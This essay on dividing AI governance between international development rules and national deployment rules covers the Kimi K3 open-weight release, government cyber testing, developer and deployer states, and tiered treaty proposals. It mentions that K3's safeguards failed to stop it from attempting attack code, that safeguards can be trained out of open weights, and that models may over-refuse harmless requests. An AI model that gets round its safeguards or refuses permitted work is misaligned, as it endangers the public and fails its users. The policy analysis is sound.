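# International Rules for Developing General-Purpose AI Models, National Rules for Deploying Them

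## How a model built in one country comes to be used in others

A general-purpose AI model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data, can do many tasks, and can be built into other companies' products. One such model may draft contracts, translate a clinic's leaflets and write software, even if its developer had none of these uses in mind. The legal definition in the EU's AI Act is also based on this generality, and covers a model that "displays significant generality", as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026).

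Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that some thirty governments helped to guide. Few companies can afford that, and most of those that do are American or Chinese, but people in nearly every other country use their models. A model therefore often affects people in countries that could not have required its developer to build it differently.

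Some terms recur in the debate over what to do about this. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Development means training, testing and securing a model, up to the decision to let others use it, and that decision is the release. Deployment means putting the model to a particular use, in a product, a workplace or a public service. (Companies often speak of "deploying" a model when they mean releasing it.)

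Lawmakers who want to bind only the most capable models usually identify them with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. It is easy to count, but Wang and colleagues object that it is only loosely related to harm. They argue that a threshold can miss a model trained with little computation that produces misinformation, and can cover a harmless climate model that needs a lot.

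### Training and testing

Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, went from launch to full publication in eleven days in July 2026, so its path is unusually easy to follow.

Developers begin training by collecting and cleaning data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing pieces of that data. Each time it errs, the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This is usually when they teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

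Throughout this process, China has most of the legal power. Moonshot has its headquarters there, and Chinese developers must file a security self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before deployment, according to Global Network Initiative's *4.3.1 “Hard” Governance in AI Deployment*. Other states can have some power too. Some developers rent computing power, and a state can regulate the data centres on its territory that supply it. A state may also object to the training data. Wang and colleagues think that any developer who trained on EU residents' personal data probably broke EU privacy law, wherever the training took place.

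Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 1*, point out that international law lets a state write rules for foreign companies that offer products on its territory, and that many market regulations work this way. But these rules are hard for a small state to enforce, because it usually cannot get hold of the people responsible or the company's assets.

Developers test their own models, and governments sometimes test them too. Moonshot opened K3 to users on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the model's hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts K3 well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps,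 compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, on a network with no active defenders. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code.

The two institutes published these findings on 23 July. Neither had any authority over Moonshot, which released the weights on schedule four days later.

### Hosted access and open weights

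A developer can release a model in two main ways, and they leave governments in very different positions.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control, and users send requests over the internet, through a chat application or an interface for other companies' software. The developer can turn customers away, correct a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off. Moonshot, for example, stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A government with power over the developer can use the same control, and an order to withdraw a hosted model takes effect in every country where people use it. However, other developers may already have trained their own models on the hosted model's outputs, a technique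 called distillation, and those models would keep working.

Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and that anyone could modify them. The files came to 1.56 terabytes, too much for an ordinary laptop but manageable for a hosting company. When the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about the release that same day, seven providers were already selling access to K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

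Once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them. Hugging Face could take the files down, which would stop many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues note that determined users can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the safeguards through further training, far more easily than with a hosted model.

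Moonshot keeps legal rights over K3 through a licence. A business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Moonshot can bring a claim against a large, visible firm that breaks these terms, but the licence is of little use against an anonymous user in a country where Moonshot has no lawyers.

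Until K3 was published on 27 July, China could have stopped its publication with one order to one company. After that, each state had legal power only over the copies and users on its own territory.

Publishing a model's weights does make it easier for outsiders to test it thoroughly. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the British and American institutes could run only some of their tests before the weights were public. AISI, the British institute, planned to run the tests it uses for other open-weight models after publication, but by then nobody could recall K3 if the results were bad.

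### Adaptation and use

Another company often changes a model before it reaches the final user. Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 that was based on an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5. According to Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor continued K2.5's pre-training on data with a heavy share of code, then trained it by trial and error on realistic programming sessions. A Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) that only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model came from the base. Cursor accessed K2.5 through the American hosting company Fireworks under a commercial partnership, according to a Moonshot statement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

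American law applies to Cursor and Fireworks, and Chinese law applies to Moonshot, whose part in the work was largely over. It is hard to say whether Cursor is now a deployer of K2.5 or the developer of a new model, and legislators have answered this differently. A regulator in a third country would also have had little information about what was inside the product, because Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users had spotted traces of it.

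Google's Gemma 2, an older and smaller model, is a better example of a chain that runs through three countries to ordinary customers. Google published the model's weights. AI Singapore, a national research network, then created SEA-LION v3 by training the 9-billion-parameter version on another 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Southeast Asian data. GoTo, an Indonesian technology company, built its own family of models on SEA-LION and used it in Dira, a voice assistant that lets customers order rides and make payments in local languages. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2* reports that 38 million people use GoTo's payment service each month and have access to Dira, though not all of them necessarily use the assistant.

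Suppose Dira mishears a customer in Jakarta and pays the wrong person. Indonesia can, by itself, fine GoTo, make it compensate the customer, require tests in Indonesian before the next version, or order the assistant off the market. Singapore has the same kind of power over AI Singapore, and the United States over Google. But if the fault lies in the weights of Gemma 2, nothing Indonesia orders GoTo to do will fix it for users elsewhere, and Google cannot fix GoTo's copy either.

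Indonesia and Singapore can use models from more than one supplier. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that SEA-LION now has variants built on four foundation models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's government funded AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which is built on a Chinese model. Developers in Africa also choose between American and Chinese models on practical grounds such as price and access, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026). A deployer can switch to a model from another country without moving its own business.

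### Developer states and deployer states

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, two legal scholars and a specialist in information systems, extended the distinction between developers and deployers from companies to countries. Developer states are home to companies that build frontier models, while deployer states have firms and public bodies that use models built elsewhere. In 2024 Hacker and colleagues counted perhaps two to four developer states and classed most of the world as deployer states. They placed countries whose companies heavily modify foreign models in a grey zone between the two. Singapore looks like a fair example of this middle group. The United States and China are also deployer states, since their hospitals, banks and ministries use frontier models.

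The labels matter because of what a state can enforce. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance—Part 2* (2024) that a deployer state needs no foreign help to punish a company on its own soil. They also expect the companies that adapt and deploy models to be numerous and often small, and so less able than a few giants to resist or outspend a regulator. That forecast is about a young market and depends on it staying competitive. They are much less hopeful about a deployer state's chances of enforcing its rules against the developers themselves.

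In late 2026 the leading frontier developers are in the United States and China. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, which all appear with Alibaba in Gordon's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, the best of which are close behind the best closed models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average lag of about four months. On the general ranking Mozilla used for 1 September, closed models held the first four places and open-weight models the next four.

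As recently as 2024, Hacker and colleagues named France alongside the United States and China as a home of the most advanced developers. Other states also train general-purpose models. A Swiss public consortium, for example, has trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. A country can inspect and control such a model from end to end. But its companies and public bodies will go on using stronger models from abroad, so the model does not make it a developer state in the sense that matters here.

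There are three views on which of these steps need rules agreed between states and which each state can regulate alone. One is that states should agree on common rules for development and release, and that each should keep its own rules for deployment. Another, which Hacker and colleagues favour, is that states where models are deployed should regulate deployers at home and work together to influence developers abroad, mainly by setting technical standards. The third is that rules should apply to the uses of AI, as Wang and colleagues recommend in most cases, while development is left to the states where it takes place.

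## The case for international rules on development and national rules on deployment

The proposal that states agree on common rules for development and release, while each keeps its own rules for deployment, rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Development largely determines which dangerous capabilities a model has.
2. The effects of those capabilities cross borders.
3. A developer state that weighs only its own losses will demand too little safety from its companies.
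4. Most effects of deployment stay in the country where it happens, and how people judge them depends on local values.
5. The authority that makes a rule should cover the area that the effects reach.

The first, second, third and fifth premises support common rules on development, while the fourth and fifth support leaving deployment to each state. Either part of the case can fail without the other. For example, if many deployments turn out to cause harm abroad, the case for national deployment rules weakens, but the case for common development rules remains.

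### OpenAI's version of 2023

Three founders of the AI developer OpenAI proposed an early form of this split in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They called for an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would oversee any AI project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards and require audits. It would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave other matters, such as "defining what an AI should be allowed to say", to individual countries.

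OpenAI divided the field by the power of the system and the kind of risk. This does not quite match the line between development and deployment, because the authority could also restrict "degrees of deployment". OpenAI may have meant limits on how widely a company could offer a system, which would count as release here, or limits on particular uses. The statement does not specify which.

OpenAI wanted no licences or audits below the threshold, for companies or for open-source projects. It thought the risks of 2023's systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies. This position suited OpenAI, which was selling such systems, but that does not make it wrong. Other proposals, including one with three layers, draw the lines elsewhere (see "Proposals that divide the rules into tiers").

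### Capabilities and where they come from

The best evidence for the first premise comes from work on filtering training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats, or the ability to generate child sexual abuse material, by filtering the data they were trained on. A deployer cannot do this filtering. GoTo's voice assistant, for example, runs on a descendant of Google's Gemma 2, but GoTo never had Gemma's training data.

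However, development does not fully determine what a model can do. With inference-time scaling, a model uses more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may weaken rules based on training compute, since the same weights can do more with more computation. Later training can also change a model a great deal, as when Cursor turned Kimi K2.5 into a coding model.

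A more serious objection is that harm depends on much more than capability. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) use the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone to a malicious web page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the model has no access to the page it links to, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They argue similarly that most of the questions someone building a biological weapon would ask are general questions about biology, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. If so, even a perfect international rule on development would prevent little misuse, and it might make models refuse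 many harmless requests.

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow some exceptions. They agree that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also want outside experts to test new models for early warning of what attackers could soon do, and a development rule could require such testing.

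Their judgement on biology is now more doubtful than it was in March 2024. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than demonstrating it, but it is hard to see which deployer could have run those tests for everyone else. The first premise looks fairly strong for a few capabilities that developers can test for and leave out, but weak for persuasive writing and other abilities with mostly innocent uses (see "Whether development can be separated from deployment").

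### Effects abroad

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a dangerous capability can do harm across borders. Someone in one country could misuse a model from a second to design a toxic chemical or attack computers in a third. Accidents could also have global consequences as people give more capable systems more important work. The paper infers that national regulation may fail to control the risks even inside the state that adopts it, because both the products and the damage can come from outside.

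Harm can also spread through dependence on the same few models. Bengio and colleagues point out that a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault can appear in many services at once. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that cross-border harms are "structurally inherent" to AI supply chains and will probably become more frequent and more severe.

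None of this establishes how much difference one release makes. Narayanan and Kapoor propose measuring its marginal risk, the risk it adds to that from existing models and other tools. If people can already download an equally capable model, a second one adds little risk, and a state that blocks it does little to protect its neighbours. In 2024 they reported that open models added little risk in the automated discovery of software flaws but substantial risk in the making of sexual images of people without their consent. Models were much weaker then, and the cybersecurity finding in particular needs redoing. But the method is sound, and researchers can use it to test the second premise separately for each harm.

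Benefits cross borders too. A Kenyan company that builds on a free Chinese model gains from a decision Kenya had no part in. If the benefits abroad exceeded the harms abroad, a developer state that considered only itself would permit too few releases. The argument therefore holds only if the effects on other countries are harmful on balance, at least for the capabilities it covers. The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models is one test case (see "How one state's release decisions affect other states").

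### Why a developer state may demand too little safety

The third premise is a standard result in economics, and a small example makes it exact. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration.

Let *s* be the level of safety that a developer state requires. Meeting it costs that state *s*²/2, so each further step costs more than the one before. The world gains *s* in avoided harm, and 30% of that benefit falls within the developer state.

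A state that counts only its own gains and losses maximises 0.3*s* − *s*²/2. A small increase in *s* brings it a gain of 0.3 per unit and a loss of *s* per unit, so it stops at *s* = 0.3. The same increase brings the world a gain of 1 per unit, so the best level for the world is *s* = 1.

| | State chooses alone (*s* = 0.3) | Best for the world (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the developer state | 0.045 | 0.5 |
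| Benefit at home | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Benefit abroad | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Developer state's net gain | 0.045 | −0.2 |
| World's net gain | 0.255 | 0.5 |

Left to itself, the developer state secures about half of the gain available to the world. Moving from 0.3 to 1 would give other countries another 0.49 but cost the developer state 0.245. Both sides could gain if the other countries gave it something worth between 0.245 and 0.49, perhaps money or access to their markets. Without that, a self-interested developer state would refuse to sign, so common rules are hard to get even though they would help the world as a whole.

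The result depends heavily on the share of the benefit that the state's own country receives. If that share were 80%, the state would choose *s* = 0.8, and the world would lose only 0.02 compared with the best outcome. The United States is a large user of its own models and a likely target for anyone who misuses them, so its share may be well above 30% for some harms.

But rivalry between states weakens their incentive to regulate. Ho and colleagues expect the geopolitical benefits of AI to make states reluctant to regulate it adequately, and Bengio and colleagues note that a state may do less on safety if it thinks others are not taking similar measures. In the example, suppose that each unit of safety also reduces the developer state's lead over a rival by 0.2. The developer state then chooses *s* = 0.1. The rival gains whatever lead the developer state loses, so the best level of safety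 for the world is still 1.

Rivers offer some evidence that governments behave this way. The US government can authorise states to run important parts of the Clean Water Act themselves. *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman, 2005) estimated that free riding by authorised states worsened water quality downstream by 4%, at an environmental cost of $17 million a year. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (Sigman, 2001) compared international rivers with domestic ones and suggested that free riding may increase pollution substantially, but the estimates changed when it allowed for other differences between countries. The direction of the effect fits the third premise, but its size tells us little about AI, and $17 million a year is not much for a country as large as the United States.

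The strongest objection is that a developer state can act alone if it sees a danger. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that the US has no incentive to bind its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the US focus on domestic governance first, on the grounds that chances for international cooperation may be brief and a country with working domestic institutions is best placed to take them.

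Domestic rules would be quicker, but a state that considers only its own people when writing them would still stop at 0.3 in the example, whatever its powers. The objection holds if the home share is high or if the state cares about foreigners for other reasons. Otherwise, it mainly explains why the developer state would stay away from the negotiations (see "Whether the states that host developers would agree to common rules").

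### Deployment and local values

When GoTo's assistant pays the wrong person, the customer, the company and the court are probably all in Indonesia. Most hospital software, exam marking and benefit decisions likewise involve people and institutions in a single country. People also disagree about what such systems should do, including how much a chatbot may say about religion and whether an employer may use AI to choose whom to dismiss.

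Governments have made different choices. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares jurisdictions that have some weight in AI but are not one of the two leading powers. Nearly all of them address the same four functions, in similar terms, and draw on the same few international reference points. They differ in almost everything else, including the legal force of their rules. Of the seventeen that define which models they mean, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector, such as finance or the courts.

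This variety is compatible with the fourth premise but does not prove it. Some of the variety must come from older legal habits or from which ministry acted first, so countries with different rules do not necessarily have different values. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) provides slightly more direct evidence. Its interviewees broadly agreed that governance should be "internationally coordinated yet nationally tailored", although those from richer and poorer countries disagreed about how to begin. But they were discussing AI systems provided as public goods, and few people would object to such a general formula.

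The main difficulty for this premise is that deployments can cross borders too. A fraud ring can run a model in one country and call victims in another. A company can use a hosted model to screen job applicants on three continents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says more generally that cross-border deployment leaves some hazards beyond any single actor's control, and Ho and colleagues attribute global effects to both deployment and development.

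The premise is only that *most* effects of deployment stay at home. Most deployments may well have mainly domestic effects while most of the total harm falls abroad, since one badly supervised system in a bank that clears international payments could do more damage abroad than a thousand chatbots used by shop assistants. The bank's home state would then have too little reason to be strict, like the developer state in the example.

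States could deal with this by agreeing on rules for a few kinds of deployment and leaving the rest to each state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also says that states can coordinate without identical regulation everywhere, as long as they pay attention to the gaps. National control also assumes that a state can get good results by regulating its deployers (see "Whether rules on deployers alone make products safer").

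### Matching the rule to the reach of its effects

The fifth premise comes from the economics of federalism, the study of what each level of government should do. In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates compared letting each locality choose how much of a public service to provide with having the central government provide the same amount everywhere. His decentralization theorem holds that local choice is at least as efficient if the benefits stay within each locality and the central government cannot provide the service more cheaply. Under those conditions, local choice is strictly more efficient when localities want different amounts.

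The earlier example can show this with a deployment rule. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that two states each set a level of strictness *d* at a cost of *d*²/2, and that neither rule affects the other state. One unit of strictness is worth 0.2 to the first state and 0.8 to the second. Choosing separately, they set *d* at 0.2 and 0.8, and their combined net gain is 0.34. The best single rule for both is *d* = 0.5, which reduces the combined gain to 0.25, about a quarter less. It also leaves the first state slightly worse off than with no rule, at −0.025. If both states wanted the same strictness, a uniform rule would give the same combined gain as separate rules.

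*On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* notes that later work favours central decisions where local governments' choices have pervasive spillovers on one another. The usual rule of thumb, given in Resources' *Thinking about Environmental Federalism*, is to assign a task to the smallest jurisdiction that takes in all the relevant benefits and costs. The legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey called this the matching principle in a 1996 article on American environmental law. They used it largely to argue for returning powers from Washington to the states, so it does not inherently favour higher authorities. Esty's *Revitalizing Environmental Federalism* puts more weight on regulators' tendency to ignore harms and benefits outside their own territory.

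Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, applied the same reasoning to AI, without citing Oates or Butler and Macey. They argued that external effects can be controlled effectively only if coordination extends as far as the effects do. They proposed an international AI organisation that would begin with non-binding guidelines and standards, because states disagreed too much and guarded their security too closely to accept a powerful regulator at the start. They thought binding oversight would probably become necessary. They also accepted that national regimes would inevitably differ, and wanted enough coordination to prevent clashes. They did not separate development from deployment, a division that the five-premise argument adds to their principle.

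Economists have found exceptions to the principle. *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that larger spillovers can sometimes shrink the advantage of central control. This can happen when local governments acting separately spend more than the centre would, because neighbours benefit from the extra spending. A developer state that set very strict rules on its own would benefit other countries in the same way, but the self-interested state in the example sets looser ones.

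A more basic problem is that the matching principle identifies who should decide but provides no way to make them do it. Oates's central government can give orders, but the world has no such government. An international rule binds only the states that accept it, and they may agree only to a weak one.

The effects of AI do not divide neatly between development and deployment. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) assessed how far four problems gave states a reason to act together in each of nine policy areas. It found strong benefits from international work on model evaluations and risk management, which belong mostly to development, and lower or mixed benefits for data privacy and bias mitigation, where national rules on use matter a good deal. These findings support the split, but others do not. The paper also found strong benefits for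 incident monitoring and content provenance (tracing where a piece of text or an image came from), which concern models already in use, and lower or mixed benefits for data provenance, which concerns training.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* lists the same four problems as reasons for coordination. Without it, Bengio and colleagues write, countries find it harder to deal with:

- harms that cross borders;
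- companies that move to places with looser rules;
- differences in governments' ability to regulate;
- incompatible national standards, which can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

Stephen Clare was a leading author of both works, so the overlap is not independent confirmation. The Safety Report also gives more space to the drawbacks of coordination, which limits national sovereignty and leaves less room to adapt rules to local institutions and culture. Negotiations among countries with different priorities can take a long time, while the best models improve noticeably from month to month. Bengio and colleagues do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and they leave open where and in what form states need to coordinate.

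They mention another drawback, the loss of regulatory experiments, which counts against common rules on development in particular. Regulators are still learning which tests and safeguards work, partly by comparing countries that take different approaches. Esty, writing about pollution in the *New York University Law Review* (1999), argued that how governments regulate generally matters much more than where they do it. A compute threshold that misses a dangerous model will miss it in every country that has adopted the threshold.

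## Proposals that divide the rules into tiers

Tiered regulation sorts models, risks or duties into levels and gives each level its own rules or its own authority. OpenAI's 2023 statement divided projects into two tiers, the most powerful and all others. Later, more detailed schemes differ over what puts a model in the top tier, what its developer must then do, who enforces those duties, and what each state may still decide for itself.

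### Stauffacher's three layers

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) proposes the scheme closest to the five-premise argument. Stauffacher argues that states need a binding agreement on very little, in response to the worry that "sovereign AI", the push by governments for AI under their own control, will make international rules impossible.

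The top layer would be a treaty on two extreme risks: loss of human control over the most advanced systems, and misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would cover only models that were trained with more than a set amount of computation, somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and had also shown capability "well beyond the prior state of the art". The next layer would be voluntary technical cooperation on matters such as testing methods, incident report formats and documentation. Each state would decide everything else, including deployment rules, content, data and industrial policy.

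Stauffacher says much less about duties and enforcement, which states would probably fight over hardest. Two recent UN bodies would be involved. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would review the threshold at fixed intervals, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance would host the negotiations. But Stauffacher does not say whether a developer above the threshold would have to get a licence, admit inspectors or keep its weights private, or who would act against a state that broke the treaty.

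The capability condition could also miss some dangerous models. Suppose one company builds a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a second company matches it a few months later. The treaty would cover the first model but arguably not the second, because the ability would no longer be beyond the state of the art. The paper's recommendations instead use the condition "demonstrated frontier capabilities", which would cover both. That wording is better, and a treaty would have to choose it explicitly.

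Stauffacher divides the rules by the severity of the risk and the size of the model. This division is close to the split between development and deployment, but not identical. For example, criminals who use a model to attack a hospital's computers are deploying it. The treaty covers cyber misuse, but the third layer leaves deployment rules to states. Presumably the treaty would require developers to guard against the attack and national law would punish the attackers, but Stauffacher does not explain this.

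### Access in return for obligations

Stauffacher expects most states to reject such a treaty unless it also helps them obtain the technology. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Rules written by the countries that already have frontier models would look to many others like an attempt to keep them out.

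The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the model for a bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and Article IV promised cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. Many in the Global South think the nuclear states kept that promise poorly, so Stauffacher wants access to AI to come early and with funding. Richer countries would help others adapt open models to their own languages, laws and health services, as AI Singapore did with Gemma 2 for Southeast Asian languages. Neighbouring countries would share computing centres, and development banks would fund open models such as Apertus, the Swiss public model. Stauffacher adds that donated computers are useless without electricity, connections and engineers, so funders should pay for all of these together.

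This bargain may not reward the states that most need persuading. In the earlier numerical example, the developer state lost by adopting the best rule for the world, and other countries had to offer it something in return. Here the developer states accept the restrictions and also pay for access. Deployer states have few or no frontier models to restrict, so they give up little. Their signatures still have some value, because a country without a frontier developer today may host one later. Stauffacher offers Washington and Beijing neutrality, since rules based on capability would apply equally to American and Chinese models.

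Access through open weights could also conflict with the binding core. There is no conflict as long as the models countries adapt are well below the threshold. Once the best open models cross it, the treaty must either let developers publish weights that nobody can recall, or stop them from publishing and end the supply of models that made joining attractive.

### The precedent of the largest banks

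Stauffacher uses banking as the precedent. In this account, governments responded to the 2008 financial crisis with common rules for the few banks whose failure could bring down the world's financial system. Each country went on regulating its other banks as it saw fit.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and regulators, identifies these banks by scoring a sample of the world's largest banks. Each bank's score is its average share of the sample's total across five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, complexity, and activity across borders. A bank with 3% of the total in every category scores 300 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. The cut-off is 130, and a bank that scores 300 must hold extra capital equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Supervisors can also use their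 judgement to add a bank that scores below the cut-off.

Stauffacher borrows from this the idea of combining a number with judgement, and pairs compute with capability. But a bank's score reflects how much the rest of the world depends on it, while compute measures only what went into a model. Stauffacher's list of the criteria also omits cross-border activity, the criterion most relevant to whether an international rule is needed. A measure closer to the bank score would count a model's foreign users and the hospitals and payment systems that rely on it. It would be a good guide to the damage a widespread fault could cause but a poor guide to the risk of misuse, because a little-used model can still help someone build a weapon.

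The banking rules were also broader than Stauffacher suggests. The Basel Committee's ordinary capital standards are meant for all internationally active banks, and the largest banks face additional rules.

The Committee has no authority over states, and these standards are not legally binding. Its members commit to writing them into their own law, but sometimes do so late or in altered form. The EU has twice postponed new rules on trading risk, largely because it was concerned that American banks would not yet face them. The precedent is therefore evidence that states will follow a common standard without a treaty, but only weak evidence that they would sign the binding treaty Stauffacher wants.

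Governments also had a strong motive of their own. Many had just paid to rescue banks based in their own countries, so they stood to receive much of the benefit of stricter banking rules, which means the home share from the earlier example was high. That share may be much lower for an AI model whose misuse could do damage anywhere.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Stauffacher leaves enforcement open, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify states whose laws and regulators meet them. It would leave companies to each state's own regulator, partly because developer states would fear that international inspectors might pass on their companies' secrets. A state whose regulator lacked the staff could ask the organisation to monitor companies on its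 behalf.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. In the strictest version, a state must write the bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each state would rather leave to others, but with the bans already in law, it would take effort not to punish.

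Aviation works partly in this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and can bar airlines from those that do not. Trager and colleagues also point to the Financial Action Task Force, which publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, although they accept that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

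The top tier consists of general-purpose models capable enough to threaten public safety. Trager and colleagues sketch a version that would require licences for projects that use more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train large models, and for data centres above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 high-end chips. A developer would describe its data, hardware and training methods to the regulator before starting, and the regulator would control access to the finished model. Their version excludes military AI, whereas Stauffacher's core includes military misuse.

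In this scheme, the international body sets standards for what a state must achieve, and the state chooses how to achieve it. The standards can cover deployment as well as development, and according to the paper, they should help with problems as local as algorithmic bias. Under the five-premise argument, covering such problems is too much international control, because biased software mostly affects the country that uses it.

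The trade bans may be hard to apply. A customs officer can identify a chip, but cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car part with help from a model from an uncertified state. Even a product's customers may not know which model it was built on. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2, for example, did not mention that it was built on a Chinese model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

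The pressure also depends on which states are outside. A small state would lose a lot if the large markets shut it out. If the United States were uncertified, members would have to give up American AI and the goods made with it, and many would refuse. The paper recognises that the strict version could collapse if a few key markets left. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could start the organisation and draw others in through trade. This seems plausible only if the main developer states are among the founders.

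### Institutions modelled on nuclear governance

Belfield's proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) relies more heavily on chips. It describes four institutions that could develop over years or decades.

The first is national regulation of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure California's law also uses. Developers would notify their government before such a run and might eventually need its approval. They would have to protect the weights from theft, report on the use of their data centres, and let independent evaluators test the model before release. Smaller runs would need no advance notice, but those models would also be tested before release.

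An International AI Agency would then make these national systems consistent. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would write standards, monitor compliance and help countries share in the benefits. It would examine companies and data centres directly, whereas Trager and colleagues' organisation would mainly examine governments, though Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. On-site inspection would come last; the IAEA took about thirteen years after its founding to settle its model inspection agreement.

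The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement based on the NPT, would penalize states that stayed out. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's standards. Belfield thinks a small group could enforce this, because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea dominate the supply chain. Buyers could not avoid the restriction for long by stockpiling chips, since each generation soon falls behind the next.

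The fourth would be a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies train frontier models together. This goes further than common rules because the participating states would share control of development. Belfield says little about ordinary uses of AI, most of which would presumably remain under national law.

The difficulty is including China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, whereas the IAEA had both the United States and the Soviet Union as members from the start. American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet the best Chinese open-weight models are still close behind the leading closed ones. The controls may have slowed Chinese developers, but they have not brought them under common rules. Belfield's agreement would at least let a state that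 came into compliance buy chips again.

### Training compute as a sorting device

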